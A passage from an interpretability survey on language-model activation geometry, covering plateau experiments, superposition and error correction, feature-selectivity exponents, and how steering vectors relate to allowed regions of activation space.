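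The normalisation step that rescales activations before each layer could also help cause the plateaus. When two activations point in different directions, the midpoint between them is shorter than either, so the rescaled point turns fastest in the middle of the path. But even for two activations at right angles, this makes the curve less than twice as steep in the middle as at its ends. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, its normalisation step, also has almost the same plateaus. That version was made by removing LayerNorm from an ordinary GPT-2 Large and training it further, so normalisation could still have helped to form the plateaus originally.

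The MLPs' sensitivity, which is how much their outputs change for a small change in input, peaks at the borders. More neurons also switch on or off per unit of distance there. The sensitivities of successive layers roughly multiply, which accounts for the sharpening. This describes how a jump arises, but not what the MLPs are computing when they produce it.

### Sparse combinations with weaker plateaus

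If activations are surrounded by plateaus because activations are sparse combinations of features, an artificial sparse combination should be surrounded by a plateau too. Giglemiani's team tested this with an SAE for GPT-2 small. At the layer they studied, the activations that the SAE reconstructed well had about 21 active entries on average. The strongest entry made up about 49% of the total strength and the second strongest about 10%.

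The team built artificial activations in three ways. In the simplest, they kept the strengths from a real activation but assigned them to random dictionary entries. In the second, they replaced each active entry with one about equally rare. In the third, they also tried to preserve the overlaps between the strongest entry's direction and those of the other active entries. They then pushed real activations towards each kind of artificial activation and recorded where the final activation changed fastest.

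| Target | Distance moved at the steepest point | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Artificial, matched for rarity and overlap | 21.7 | 56% |
| Artificial, matched for rarity | 24.9 | 57% |
| Artificial, random entries | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random point with matched covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

Measured by distance, only the most carefully matched targets resembled real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues took this as evidence against a "bag of SAE latents", the idea that any collection of entries with suitable strengths makes a realistic activation. But the most carefully matched targets were also closer to the starting point. Measured as a share of the path, all three artificial kinds were about equally similar to real activations and clearly different from random points. This second measure supports sparse combinations but gives little reason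 to think that it matters which entries they contain.

The plateau test gave a different result. Here the artificial activations were the starting points, and the team measured how far it could push them before the final activation moved by 20. Real activations could be pushed furthest. The most carefully matched artificial ones could be pushed about as far as random points, and those matched only for rarity could be pushed less far still. SAE reconstructions of real activations kept their plateaus, so the difference came from the choice of entries rather than the SAE's errors.

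Having few active features is therefore not enough to produce a plateau. The artificial points have the usual number of entries at the usual strengths, so they lie in the allowed region as the SAE defines it. The random points probably lie outside it, but they did at least as well. Plausibly, the model has had no training on the artificial points' combinations of entries, because arbitrary entries rarely make sense together. This supports the earlier point that real activations occupy only a small part of the allowed region.

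Vector length could account for some of the difference. In real activations, the directions of entries active together tend to overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.29, so unrelated entries at the same strengths would usually add up to a shorter vector. A push of fixed size turns a shorter vector through a larger angle. Repeating the experiment with vector length held constant would settle this. The experiment also covers only one early layer of one small model.

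### Mixtures of words

Researchers have also interpolated before the first layer, by giving a model a mixture of two token embeddings. A technique called Soft Thinking mixes embeddings while a model reasons step by step. At each step, it feeds back an average of the embeddings of likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. This was meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

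In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that this mostly doesn't happen. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's prediction after a mixture was nearly identical to its prediction after the most likely token alone, and often completely different from its prediction after the second most likely token.

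That is less surprising given how uneven the mixtures were. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured the weights in the same model and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats. For a mixture of two tokens, this corresponds to weights of about 96% and 4%. They report a cosine similarity of 0.996 between activations from the mixture and from the top token alone, but mixing in 4% of another token would leave the activations similar even in a model with no plateaus.

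Wu's team also ran a fairer test, using steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions and weighting them 60% and 40%. They applied the model's output layer to activations at intermediate layers to see which tokens each activation would make most likely. For the first two or three layers, continuations of both tokens became more prominent. After that, the first token's continuations dominated and the second's faded. The later layers suppressed most of the second token's effect, even though its 40% weight was far too large to count as slight interference.

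This seems to be a product of ordinary training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch to solve graph puzzles using continuous vectors as intermediate steps. These models did represent several possible next steps at once. In a two-layer model, removing the vectors cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In models that had first learned ordinary next-token prediction, removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

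Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from similar interpolations. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The answer moved smoothly from yes to no, and the model classed every mixture as a fruit. When they asked for the mixture's most common colour, several models answered "green" for intermediate mixtures, although they answered "red" or "yellow" for the unmixed embeddings.

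Their own measurements make the transitions look less gradual. Across 50 pairs of objects, they divided the steepest slope of each answer's probability by that probability's total range. If the whole path has length 1, a straight line scores 1. The six models averaged 6.2, ranging from about 5 to about 9. An S-shaped curve with a score of 6.2 makes 80% of its change within about 18% of the path. Such a curve is smooth but still has a plateau at each end.

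The green answer is harder to reconcile with a strict division into an apple region and a banana region, since neither end produces it. But the model could give this answer without a concept of an intermediate fruit. If green is the second choice for both fruits, averaging their scores would lower red and yellow and leave green on top. In that case, information from both embeddings reaches the output. "Apple" and "banana" are also similar words, and Janiak's team found that similar texts often have no sharp border between them.

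### Why are disallowed points so harmless?

Interpolated points should lie outside the allowed region, yet the output often matches that of one endpoint. We can gauge how serious this conflict is at a point 30% of the way from A to B, where the GPT-2 small curves usually begin to steepen. If A and B share no features, A's features leave about 16% of that point's squared length unaccounted for. At the midpoint, they leave half unaccounted for.

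However, real activations in this layer have much in common. The angles of 42–53° between them correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.60 to 0.74. If the common part consists of features that both activations have at equal strength, the missing share falls to 3–4% at the 30% point and 7–12% at the midpoint. This doesn't resolve the puzzle, because the common part doesn't distinguish one text from another, and a layer can cancel a constant vector with its offsets. The original percentages still apply to the part that varies. The midpoint would also need up to 42 SAE entries, whereas the number in real activations is rarely far from 21.

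Superposition suggests that error correction explains why random pushes have little effect at first. A uniformly random push in 768 dimensions changes a typical feature's reading by only about 4% of the push's length, and the most affected of 20,000 features by only about 15%. Later layers could remove many such small changes by ignoring anything below a threshold. Pushes with matched covariance are less evenly spread, but the same explanation could apply to them.

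A threshold explains the results less well when the move is towards another real activation. At the 30% point, B's strongest feature has 30% of its usual strength, or about 15% of an activation's total on the SAE's averages. A's second strongest feature has 70% of its usual strength, or about 7% of the total. A single threshold high enough to remove B's main feature would therefore remove everything from A except its strongest feature. Different features could have different thresholds, or the network could recover A's weaker features from the earlier tokens, which the patch leaves untouched. But competition between features would be a simpler explanation, with the stronger of the two main features suppressing the other.

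This kind of competition would make the network behave like a classifier that divides activation space into regions. It would explain why the jump towards another real activation comes on average at 52% of the path, almost exactly where B overtakes A. It would also explain why a 40% share of a second token fades over several layers, and why borders sharpen during training as the model learns distinctions that matter for the next token. This account doesn't require more features than dimensions. The green answers suggest that the competition is incomplete, at least between similar words.

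The third explanation is that models behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs. Heimersheim and Mendel raised this themselves, writing that the first experiment may show only that GPT-2 "is weird if you go off distribution". This could explain why random points and artificial sparse combinations are fragile, since training had no reason to make them stable. It explains interpolation less well, because the points there are also unfamiliar but the output changes in an orderly way, staying close to one text's output and then switching to the other's.

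Part of the robustness may not need a special mechanism. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) explains why small errors shrink relative to the activation as they pass through a network. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and if the activation grows faster than the error, the error's share falls. The largest reduction came in the first layer, where the activation grew about elevenfold. Heimersheim and Mendel patched after the first layer, so that reduction doesn't affect their results. This dilution can lower the whole curve, but it can't create a jump because it reduces small and large disturbances by a similar factor.

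Later layers don't simply erase the disturbance either. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small but finite perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank only near the end. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models read two sentences, one with noise added to its activations. Up to a threshold noise level, the models answered easy questions about the sentences perfectly. Within part of that range, they could also identify which sentence had the noise, so the noise must have left a usable trace without harming the answers.

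A plateau shows that later layers produce nearly the same output from a range of points, but real activations may never reach those points. Activations could lie near small subspaces even if moving them far from those subspaces barely changes the output. The experiments are evidence against the further inference that leaving the allowed region should quickly disrupt the output. To tell whether error correction for superposed features explains why the output changes so little, we need to compare pushes of equal size along single features and along mixtures of features.

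## Experiment: does the model respond more to single features than to mixtures?

If error correction for superposed features explains why models tolerate large changes to their activations, a push along one feature should change the output at a shorter distance than a push along a mixture of features. This prediction comes from a theory of how networks could compute with features in superposition, and researchers tested it on language models in 2026.

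### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The theory covered so far concerns storing features and reading them back. In computation in superposition, a layer also calculates more functions of its features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the layer has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are on. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the two features, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

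The design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the active features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if at least two of them are active. The AND of features A and B is the average output of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons are connected to both A and B. If only A and B are active, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A, C and D are active but B is not, only the two or three of these neurons that are also connected to C or D output anything, so the average is about 0.1. The layer therefore approximates all 499,500 ANDs with about a fiftieth as many neurons as ANDs. This depends on few features being active at once. With A and nine other features active, the average for A and B would be about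 0.45 even though B is off.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. These results describe very large networks. For 1,000 features, the formula in their proof gives about five million neurons, ignoring constants, which is ten times as many as the obvious design.

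They also prove that a linear probe could read all these ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model uses what the probe reads. Changing the activation and measuring the model's response tests use more directly.

### Why errors need correcting between layers

An AND that should be 0 but comes out at 0.1 is a small error, but the next layer takes it as input, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. If each layer doubled it, an error of 0.02 would exceed 0.5 after five layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

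1. It reads each feature from the noisy activation with a dot product.
2. It adds each reading, with a random sign, to a small random set of neurons.
3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which works if the total is within 1/3 of the right one.

Rounding removes small interference but preserves real signals, because they are whole numbers. With these layers, a network of width d can carry out sparse computations on about d^1.5 features through a very large number of layers. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

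At that width, however, the construction would fail. With 100 active features out of 100,000, each neuron would combine the readings of about 156 features. Their typical errors of 0.16 would add up to about 2, six times what the rounding can remove. A real model would need a more efficient mechanism or far fewer features. The theorem shows that networks with such layers can compute reliably, but it doesn't show whether every network that computes in superposition needs them.

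Any mechanism of this kind has to treat feature directions differently from others. Interference produces small false readings on many features, while a real signal produces a large reading on one. In 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 0.6 along one feature raises that feature's reading by 0.6 and typically changes any other reading by about 0.01. If later layers ignore readings below 0.5, they still respond to this push. If we split the same push equally between two perpendicular features, each reading rises by only 0.42, and the layers ignore both. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

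Some evidence from a very small network suggests that training can produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of them perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 inputs, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The network has only one hidden layer, so the experiment can't show whether training would also produce error correction between layers.

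An earlier version of this network had looked like an example of computation in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts that Bhagat and colleagues argued it mostly exploited a term that mixed the inputs into the targets. Having fewer neurons than features is consistent with several mechanisms, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out, so counting dimensions can't identify computation in superposition.

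### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had no list of true features for a language model, so they tested candidates. Their main experiment used Gemma-2-9B and rotated activations at constant length, as in the earlier plateau experiments:

1. Take the activation at the last token of a five-token web text, at layer 2.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. Use the median over 30 texts.
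3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat for a range of mixtures of two directions.

For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach separately. They first tried a single threshold for all pairs, but it failed because some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others on one measure of response. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive crossed it almost at once.

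They made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation before mixing them. The mixture is cos φ times the first direction plus sin φ times the second, so it is purely the first at φ = 0°, an equal mixture at 45°, and purely the second at 90°.

Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions separately, and α the angle for a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the equation

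(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The two terms are the sizes of the push along each direction, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau on its own. These relative sizes trace a quarter of a circle when plotted against each other if p = 2. For a larger p, the curve bulges towards a square. These curves are called superellipses. A perfect square would mean that each direction had its own threshold, unaffected by the push along the other.

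### What p = 2 and p = 4 predict

Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20°. In an equal mixture, each direction receives 1/√2 of the push, and the equation simplifies to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin 20°

With p = 2, the factor is 1, so the pure directions and their mixture all break the plateau at 20°. With p = 4, the factor is about 1.19, so the mixture has to be pushed about 19% further and breaks the plateau at 24°. Independent thresholds would give a factor of √2 and an angle of about 29°.

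An exponent of 2 can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions. Suppose the response to a push v depends on

w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + … + wₙ|fₙ·v|^p

where the weights w state how sensitive the model is to each feature. With p = 2, this is a quadratic form, which can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares along at most d perpendicular axes, however many features it started with. For example, take three directions 120° apart in a plane, with equal weights. The sum of squares is 1.5 times the squared length of the push in every direction, so the response contains no trace of the three. Unequal weights don't help, because some mixtures of the most sensitive features will then produce a larger response than the least sensitive feature.

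At a realistic size, with 100,000 equally weighted random features in 4,096 dimensions, a push in a random direction would have to be longer than a push along a feature to have the same effect. It would have to be 2% longer if p = 2, 38% longer if p = 3, and 2.7 times as long if p = 4.

### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features. The first were contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations of two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33, covering 14 concepts such as wealth and honesty, 10 natural languages and nine programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions that were already nearly perpendicular. The second were the 33 most active entries of a sparse autoencoder. The third came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches, without labelled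 text, for the directions that change a later layer the most.

The experiment also used three kinds of control directions. The first were the directions along which activations vary the most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The second were random directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. The third and most demanding were random-difference directions, each the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. These favour the same high-variance dimensions as contrastive directions but correspond to no concept.

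| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.4% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.9% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is clearly separate from the controls. The MELBO result is much less certain because its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps all three controls. The effect is small in every case. For example, if two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 20°, the average exponent implies that an equal mixture of them breaks it at 21.3°.

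The result for contrastive directions is robust, though. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found it in five more models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 families. They also varied the layers, the threshold, the measure of response and the kind of text, and replaced rotations with straight-line pushes. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all variations.

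### Rotating away from the candidates

If contrastive directions are close to directions that the model treats specially, rotating them away should lower the exponent. For 40 pairs, gradually rotating each direction towards a random one lowered the median exponent steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This drop makes it unlikely that the fitting procedure itself produces exponents above 2.

They then applied the method to a toy network with known features. Dmitry Vaintrob designed this network, which receives two active features plus random noise and has to remove the noise. It has 1,024 neurons and, depending on the version, between 4,096 and 16,384 features. In the version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a push length of 4.1 to 4.3 along two single features, 4.7 along an equal mixture of the two, and 5.9 along a random direction.

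Across the three sizes, the true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the true features gave lower exponents of 2.3–2.6, about the same as in the language models. So if contrastive directions only roughly match a model's true features, the exponent for those features could be well above 2.42.

The toy network is useful for checking the method but doesn't show that language models correct errors. Vaintrob built error correction into the network, and the researchers tuned only a few settings instead of training its weights. The network also has binary features and an unusual activation function, so the similarity between its exponents and those of language models could be a coincidence.

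The fitted exponent could also be too low because the fit assumes that a push affects only the two directions being tested, when it also slightly changes the readings of all the other features. With 100,000 equally weighted random features in 4,096 dimensions and a true exponent of 3, those small changes together would contribute about 0.6 times as much as the feature being pushed. An equal mixture would then need a push 7% longer than a single feature would, instead of 12%, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.5. We don't know the real number of features or their weights, but the example shows that an exponent near 2.4 does not rule out much stronger selectivity.

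### Sensitivity and selectivity

The result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seems to contradict preliminary work that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported in March 2026. They pushed activations of three models along contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender. These pushes changed later layers at much smaller angles than pushes along random-difference directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones, which the researchers took as evidence that SAEs don't find the features that models compute with.

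The March experiment measured sensitivity, or how soon a push along a single direction has an effect. The exponent p instead measures selectivity, because the fit divides each push by the amount that direction needs on its own to have an effect. A model can be no more sensitive to a direction than to a random one and still be more sensitive to it than to its mixtures with other directions, which may be the case for SAE directions.

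The choice of entries also differed. In March the researchers mainly used entries that were active on the text being tested, though they got similar results with entries drawn at random from the dictionary. In June they used the 33 most active entries out of about 16,000. Highly active entries may be unusual, since some SAE entries represent dense signals such as position in a sentence. The exponent of 2.28 therefore may not hold for the thousands of rarer entries, which matter most for superposition.

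### Searching for directions with a high exponent

With a reliable test for features, researchers could search for directions that pass it without needing labelled examples. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent p. They tentatively concluded that a feature needs an exponent above 2, but that many directions with high exponents do not otherwise behave like features. They have not published the details of these experiments.

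In a later note, Ferreira da Silva describes applying the test to the J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. Across 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words, the test found no sign that Qwen3.6-27B responds more to single directions than to mixtures, though it did find this for contrastive directions. The J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, so he and Heimersheim lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and the test.

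*in search of natural features* (Vaintrob, 2026) describes a related search on a version of GPT-2 small. Vaintrob scored each direction by how much more an MLP layer amplifies strong signals along it than weak ones, because a layer that removes noise should amplify strong signals more. SAE directions scored higher than random ones. But when he started from the activations of more than 100,000 tokens and repeatedly adjusted each direction to raise its score, he always ended at one of four directions, associated with the word "the", spaces, the continuation of a word, and abstract nouns. He suspects that most of these are not features in the usual sense, and that the method may partly be rediscovering the directions of greatest variance.

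These preliminary results suggest that the directions a layer cleans up most strongly are not necessarily the ones that carry separate meanings. Layers also correct one another in ways that may be unrelated to interference. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025), layers in five of seven major families of open models counteract part of the preceding layer's output on nearly all tokens. That correction acts in a small subspace, whereas error correction for superposition must protect more directions than the space has dimensions.

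### From selectivity to allowed regions

As predicted earlier, shorter pushes are enough to alter later layers along single candidate features than along mixtures. But a network could behave this way without superposition. If it had only d features along perpendicular directions, each with its own threshold, mixtures would still need longer pushes and the exponent p would be above 2. So although superposition with error correction implies an exponent above 2, finding one does not establish superposition. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so it could represent the 33 contrastive directions without superposition. An exponent above 2 for more than 3,584 clearly different directions in the same layer would be stronger evidence.

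Even a linear network could produce an exponent above 2 for a particular pair of directions. If the two directions' effects on the later layer had a cosine similarity of −0.11, they would partly cancel, and an equal mixture would need a 6% longer push, as with p = 2.42. If one direction were reversed, the effects would reinforce each other, and the mixture would need a push about 5% shorter. The sweep used only positive amounts of both directions, so it can't separate this cancellation from a threshold. We expect such cancellations to average out over 318 pairs, as they seem to in the controls, unless the contrastive directions' effects oppose each other more often than not. Repeating the sweep with one direction reversed would distinguish cancellation from a threshold.

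The exponent also doesn't measure where activations lie. Like the plateau experiments, this experiment shows how later layers respond to points that ordinary text may never produce. Activations could fill the whole space even if the exponent were high, or lie near small subspaces even if it were exactly 2.

A mixture of two features is also a poor example of a disallowed point. If an activation has 100 active features, pushing it along a mixture of two inactive ones raises the count to only 102, which is still allowed. An exponent above 2 therefore supports the idea that feature directions are special, but it provides little evidence about whether the model treats the edge of the allowed region as a boundary.

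Mixtures of many features would test this more directly and should produce a larger effect. If the same equation holds for q perpendicular features to which the model is equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs a push q^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a single feature does. With p = 2.42, the push must be 49% longer for 100 features, compared with 6% for two. With p = 2.03, the average for random directions, it must be only about 3% longer for 100 features.

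## Steering and probing: two predictions compared with practice

Researchers steer a model by pushing its activations, much as in the plateau experiments, but they choose the direction for its effect on the text and usually push at many tokens. They probe a model by taking the dot product of its activations with a chosen direction, without changing the activations. If activations lie near many small subspaces, long steering vectors should mostly push a model into states that ordinary text never produces, and probe scores should be close to zero on most tokens.

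### Which steering vectors keep an activation allowed

If an activation has 100 active features of equal strength, all at right angles, then by Pythagoras each feature's strength is a tenth of the activation's length. If the text so far is neutral, we can add a feature for a cheerful tone at the usual strength by adding a vector a tenth as long as the activation. The activation then has 101 active features, none unusually strong, so it is still allowed.

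A longer vector along the same feature leaves the number of active features at 101 but makes that feature abnormally strong. It also weakens the other active features, because most layers rescale the activation before using it. The table compares this with a vector of the same length made of many inactive features, assuming that this second vector is orthogonal to the active features.

| Length relative to the activation | Strength if the vector is one feature | Squared length outside the subspace if it is many | Original features after rescaling |
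|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | the usual strength | 1% | over 99% of their strength |
| 0.33 | 3.3 times the usual | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 10 times the usual | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 20 times the usual | 80% | 45% |

Vectors that combine several inactive features, such as one for the style of a sports report, fall between these extremes. A soft limit of about 120 active features leaves room for about 20 more. Twenty features at their usual strengths add up to a vector 0.45 times as long as the activation. By feature count, a vector of several hundred inactive features exceeds the limit at any length, but a short one hardly moves the activation away from its subspace. The prediction is therefore severe only for long vectors that combine many inactive features.

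Subtracting the cheerful direction weakens the cheerful feature in a cheerful text but gives it a negative strength in a neutral one.

### What a steering vector contains

The most common steering vector is a difference of means, like the contrastive directions of the previous section. A sentiment vector, for example, could be the average activation on positive film reviews minus the average on negative ones. Under superposition, this vector is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how much the feature's average strength differs between the two sets. It includes sentiment, but also anything else that happens to be more common in positive reviews, such as recommendations to a friend.

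The vector also contains accidental differences between the reviews. Suppose that each review has 100 active features of strength 1, that the two reviews in a pair share none of them, and that sentiment differs by 1. After averaging over N pairs, the accidental part has a squared length of about 200/N. With 50 pairs, that is four times the squared length of the sentiment part. With 400 pairs, it is half, and the vector's cosine similarity to the true direction is about 0.82.

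An SAE entry can also be a mixture of features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 orthogonal features, 11 of them active on average. When the SAE could use only five entries, it mixed correlated features, which gave a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary with the same limit (4.88). Steering with such an entry switches on several features at once. They give the example of a token that would have to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. They suspect this explains some disappointing SAE steering results, but they didn't test it.

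### A synthetic test of steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested differences of means on synthetic activations with a known concept direction. Each activation was a multiple of that direction plus k other features. They varied:

- the number of dimensions d, from 512 to 5,120
- the number of features per dimension, n/d, which was 1, 10 or 100
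- the target coherence (the largest overlap between two feature directions), from 0.04 to 0.24
- the number of active features k, which was 20, 40, 80 or 120
- the gap between the concept's average strength in positive and negative examples, from 0.2 to 1.8, when other active features had an average strength of 3.

Bhattarai and Alhanai did four runs for each combination, or 6,000 in total, with 400 pairs in each run. They measured how well the recovered vector matched the true direction and how clearly the two sets of activations separated. Their best measure of separation was a signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the difference of means, divided by the total variance within the two sets. Its rank correlation with the match to the true direction was 0.91, while its correlation with k was only −0.33 and with coherence practically zero. They concluded that separation predicts steering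 because it indicates whether the vector matches the concept's direction, not because it reflects how sparse the activations are.

The arithmetic of averages explains much of this result. If the background features are independent in the two sets, the accidental part of a difference of means has an expected squared length equal to the total variance divided by the number of pairs N. The cosine similarity c between the recovered and true directions then follows from the signal-to-noise ratio R:

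c² ≈ 1 − 1/(N·R)

With N fixed at 400, R almost determines c. A smooth Gaussian background without any features would give the same relation, so the correlation of 0.91 is not evidence for superposition.

The weak correlation with k partly reflects the ranges tested. The background variance is proportional to k, which varied sixfold, while the squared gap varied 81-fold. At the largest gap, the same arithmetic gives a cosine similarity of about 0.85 for k = 20 but only about 0.55 for k = 120, so the number of active features matters when the gap is fixed. The coherence result is also hard to interpret because some of the targets are impossible. By the Welch–Rankin bound, any 51,200 directions in 512 dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.044.

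The same measure of separation also predicted steerability well in six real models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82 across 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Steerability is how fast a model's preference for the target answer grows as the researcher increases the steering vector's multiplier. The agreement with the synthetic data is indirect, because nobody knows the true directions in a real model. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because a longer difference of means gives a bigger push at the same multiplier, and its squared length is the numerator of the separation ratio. On the personality datasets, though, the full ratio usually predicted steerability better than the numerator or denominator alone. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and did not measure fluency, so their experiment can't show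 whether the steered activations were out of distribution.

### Strength and fluency

Steering can work at lengths where the spiky picture predicts little trouble. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards abstaining from questions. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a vector a tenth as long as the activation raised abstentions by 44 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Even if that vector were orthogonal to every active feature, only about 1% of the steered activation's squared length would lie outside the subspace those features span.

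However, comparing a steering vector's length with the activation's can be misleading. Gemma's activations were much longer, and Sadeghi and Becker used vectors only a hundredth as long as the activation. If a constant vector makes up 99% of an activation's squared length, the part that varies between tokens is a tenth as long as the whole activation. A steering vector a tenth as long as the activation is then as long as that varying part.

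Moderate steering often reduces fluency only slightly. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering lowered the average fluency score from 4.16 to 3.98. Mean perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 2.27 to 2.48. Much stronger steering destroys fluency. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes an experiment that subtracted concept directions at up to twice the activation's length. At the maximum, the outputs had lost most of the concept and nearly all of their fluency, for every method and model.

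This collapse fits the prediction, but it would also happen without spikes. With a push twice the activation's length, even a single feature would be 20 times its usual strength, and the original features would fall to 45% of theirs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) develops a theory of how steering strength changes next-token probabilities and checks it on eleven models. It finds that some effects are not monotonic, so a stronger push does not always produce more of the intended change.

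Random vectors are a more useful comparison, since they combine nearly all features and should leave the allowed region fastest. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that random vectors left perplexity near its baseline, while learned vectors raised it sharply. For one vector derived from prompts about fabrication, perplexity was 5.2 at a multiplier of −0.5, 7.3 at −1 and 13.9 at −1.5. For a vector derived from responses, it rose from 8 to 48 to 276.

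If the vectors had similar lengths, this contradicts the simplest form of the prediction, in which damage depends on distance from the allowed region. As in the plateau experiments, either error correction or the uneven variance of activations could explain it. Testing random vectors with the same covariance as real activations would help separate these explanations.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of damage. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strong steering made Qwen2.5 switch into Chinese, with perplexity above 2,400. Gemma 3 repeated words such as "contentment", which gave low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity fell slightly when steering strength rose tenfold.

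Damage also builds up over a text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language at randomly chosen tokens. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. The earlier plateau experiments changed only one token, so they probably understate the damage the same push would do in ordinary steering.

### Inputs that respond differently

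The same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about personality and behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the steering vector.

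Superposition is one possible explanation. If two examples differ in the target feature and ten others of equal strength, their difference has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the target direction, which falls to 0.07 with 200 others. When pairs have many incidental differences, their difference vectors therefore point in less similar directions and give a noisier average. Braun prefers a different explanation, that many behaviours have no single direction and are poorly approximated by one vector.

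Steering also changes answers more easily when the model is less confident. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, steering towards abstention turned 18 to 44 percentage points of the wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently into abstentions, but only 2 to 5 points of those it repeated almost every time. Random vectors with the same side effect on unrelated text converted 1 to 9 points of the inconsistent errors. We would expect this if activation space has stable regions. Uncertain answers would lie closer to the borders than confident ones, so even a push in a random direction could change some of them.

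### Keeping steered activations near the data

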